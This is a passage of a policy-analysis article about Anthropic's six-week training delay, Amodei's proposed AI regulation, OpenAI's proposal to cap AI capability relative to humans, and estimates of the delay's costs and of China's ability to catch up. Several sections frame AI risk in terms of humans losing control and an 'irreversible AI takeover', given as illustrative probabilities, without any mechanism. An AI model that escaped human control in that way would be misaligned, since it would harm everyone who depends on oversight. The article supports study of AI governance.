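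For the fifth principle, he also considered limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. He prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their systems safer. Under them, a company with good safeguards could move ahead, but a limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike.

Amodei wants the law to leave states free to adopt stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. His essay is not the text of a bill, and a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress, which became public in October, was much weaker. Tech Trenches reports that the draft would have overridden some state rules and let the government ask a court to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After criticism,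 an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law.

### OpenAI's essay of the same day

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people. They argue that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

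This goes further than Amodei's proposal in one way. Under his principles, a developer with good enough safeguards could keep building more capable models. Altman and Brockman would also have society decide how far beyond human ability it wants AI to go.

They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and raising that chance to 50% lowers the perplexity to 2.

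Perplexity would be an awkward basis for a shared standard. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The article also notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would give those jobs to the government, while Altman and Brockman write mainly about standards that developers agree among themselves.

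### What the delay buys

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, and it is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports that it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to judge how much that number matters without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic is also improving its training data and replacing outside software with its own.

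Some of this work is worth finishing before pretraining starts, because weights can't be stolen before they exist and bad training data is easier to fix before a model has learned from it. But Anthropic could have moved staff and repaired its systems without a delay, so not all of these gains are due to it.

The AI Futures Project, which published Westover's criticism of safety cases, has estimated how much each measure would slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days for the six-week training delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

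The number is so small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. If its methods keep improving, it can start training in January with better methods than it would have had in November, and so recover most of the lost time. Lifland expects the waiting periods to have a much larger effect.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
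| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single delay because it applies to each new model. Suppose a company develops four generations of models before reaching some dangerous ability. A 14-day wait after each one could total eight weeks. The delay would be shorter in practice, because staff can keep working with the previous model, but it would still grow with each generation. This is probably why the later milestone in the table moves further.

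These estimates come from a computer model of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's researchers supply assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve, and compare when AI would reach each milestone with and without the restriction. The figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland describes the uncertainty about the longer wait as high. He also generously assumes that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might be able to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

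The two to three days also measure only one benefit. If better security prevents someone from stealing the new model, the delay could be worth far more than its effect on the timeline. And Lifland thinks even a 14-day wait is useful practice for a longer one.

### The case for stopping now

The AI Futures Project thinks all of this is far too little. It wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. In its view, nobody should build AI that could threaten humanity's existence until researchers know with high confidence how to do so safely. Lifland expects learning this to take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

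If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to go ahead, the project would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China. The project's standard is therefore strict only while rivals can be persuaded to stop.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, uses invented numbers to illustrate how much risk the fallback might involve. In its example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation by the United States alone reduces this to about 40%. With three leading companies, that works out to a limit of roughly 1% per company per month, which the project calls enormously high compared with the limit in aviation.

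### What the delay costs

Amodei called the delays to Anthropic's commercial releases and internal use costly, but no one has published an estimate of the lost revenue. In the prospectus it published for investors before selling shares, Anthropic warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress compared with competitors. The company kept selling its current products, so most of the loss will come later, if its next models reach customers late.

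The share price is a poor measure of that loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But MSCI, a major index provider, was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known about the training delay for a month from the prospectus, so the price change that day couldn't show how much they expected the delay to cost.

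A delay also hurts people who would benefit from more capable AI. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and this matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths a delay could cause. About 165,000 people die each day worldwide. The calculation assumes that advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that any delay in building it delays the cures by the same amount. The table compares the lives lost with the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. The last column uses the rule from the worked example at the start to give the reduction in that chance at which waiting breaks even.

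| Delay in the cures | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 days | About 200,000 | 0.003 percentage points |
| Six weeks | About 3.5 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| Five years | About 150 million | 1.9 percentage points |

On these assumptions, a six-week delay is easy to justify if it reduces the risk at all, though nobody could measure so small a reduction. Whether a five-year pause is justified depends on the initial risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% would reject the pause, because more people would die from the delay than would be saved by eliminating the risk. A much longer pause would be acceptable to someone who believes the AI Futures Project's example, in which careful regulation cuts the risk by 35 percentage points.

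The calculation probably overstates the lost benefits, since patients would also have to wait for clinical trials and factories. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the catastrophe much worse. Semafor's *View* argues that today's AI could support years of innovation and economic growth even if frontier development stopped. This argument is more convincing for office work than for diseases that current models can't help cure.

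Another objection to short pauses comes from a 2023 debate described in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Critics argued that computers would keep improving during a pause, so companies would make up the lost ground in one sudden jump when it ended, which might be more dangerous than gradual progress. Six weeks is too short for much of a jump, but Anthropic's continuing research will have a similar effect on a small scale.

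In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the disadvantages. They recommend starting with measures that would be worthwhile even if AI never becomes able to automate its own research, such as giving the government a better view of what companies are doing.

### Ground lost to American rivals

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

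Amodei's description and Lifland's estimate are hard to reconcile if both are taken at face value. Anthropic loses very little of its lead if its continuing research makes up for nearly all of the delay, so a loss of several weeks would mean that the delay slows its progress more than Lifland estimates. Anthropic could still lose six weeks of sales from the new model without falling six weeks behind in what it knows how to build.

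### Would China catch up?

Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, and many people assume that China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that Chinese developers would probably slow down too because they depend heavily on American models.

ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Chinese developers can also copy techniques that American companies have already proved, or buy training data a few months later for much less.

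The argument uses three figures:

- **7 months** is how far Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on average, according to the research organisation Epoch.
- **13 months** is how far behind they would be without distillation, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It based this on the leading American developers having roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI.
- **6.5 months** is the institute's estimate of how much of that gap distillation closes.

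These figures are consistent, because 13 minus 6.5 is 6.5, close to the 7 months that Epoch observed. They also suggest why using less computing power might set the United States back less than people expect. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same, each is worth a little over three months, so American companies could give up half their computing power and lose about a quarter of the 13-month advantage.

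ChinaTalk suggests that holding back finished models might not harm the United States. If every American company kept its new models private for an extra six months while continuing its research, Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The table shows three possible results from a starting gap of seven months.

| How far the hold sets Chinese developers back | Gap between the public models | Gap between the best models, including private ones |
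| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 1 month | 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 13 months |

ChinaTalk's example is close to the last row, where customers see no change in the American lead while the real lead grows. In the first row, Chinese companies could sell models almost as good as any American model on the market, but the best American models would still be as far ahead as before, unless lost sales left American companies with less money for research.

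The argument has several weak points. The 13-month gap is an estimate of what would happen without distillation, so nobody has observed it. The 6.5-month figure rests on scarce evidence, including experiments with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Epoch dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead because American companies often use their best models privately first.

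A six-month hold might also set Chinese developers back by less than six months. They could still learn from older American models, and from spies, leaks and published research, which don't depend on a release. ChinaTalk rejects another objection, that Chinese developers make better use of their computing power. It argues that companies with more computing power can run more experiments, and that China's best discoveries help American companies too.

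American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese developers will learn less from each release, so delaying releases will slow them less. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the defences, and customers who use a model to write software can still see the code it writes and many of its actions.

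The argument applies only partly to Anthropic's measures. Its release hold keeps its new models away from Chinese developers, but those developers can still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models. The training delay and the 14-day wait slow Anthropic's research itself, and ChinaTalk expects that to use up some but not all of the American lead. The case for holding models back is much stronger for a rule that covers every American company than for one company acting alone.

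### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also decides itself when its safety work is good enough to continue. The 14-day wait has the same problem, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check whether staff follow the rule.

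The blog also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its prospectus of 26 October, where it said it had decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The company described this to investors as a risk, but 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei presented it as an example of responsible behaviour.

The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable. A company that makes false statements in a prospectus risks legal action, and Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also made the decision before listing its shares, when news of a delay could have discouraged buyers. The prospectus doesn't prove that the delay will last six weeks, or that the planned November date was realistic.

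Embedded evaluators could settle some of these doubts. They could look at the original schedule, record when training starts and check which projects use a new model during its first 14 days. Zvi thinks the companies are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. But evaluators could confirm a date without revealing secrets, so Anthropic could answer the simplest charge fairly easily.

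### Would regulation protect incumbents?

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's proposals would let the largest developers write the rules and then shut others out. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait much more easily than one trying to catch up.

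Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from many of their requirements. According to the legal publication Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions free them from extra work. The exemptions also don't help companies that grow large enough to challenge the leaders, and those are the companies incumbents have most reason to fear.

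The effect would differ between the five principles. Testing and audits take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The waiting period might burden the leading company more if it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does. The leader would then have to wait, while a company that was catching up could use its new model at once. Lawmakers could reduce the cost of testing by funding it publicly or by giving smaller developers a simpler process.

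Le Pogam also objects that Amodei gives officials the power to stop a model without explaining who would control the officials. Lifland admits that disputes over which models to block are unavoidable while risk assessment is so uncertain, but he would rather give the government this power than trust companies to judge their own risks. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process. Anthropic wanted much the same after the government forced it to suspend Fable 5.
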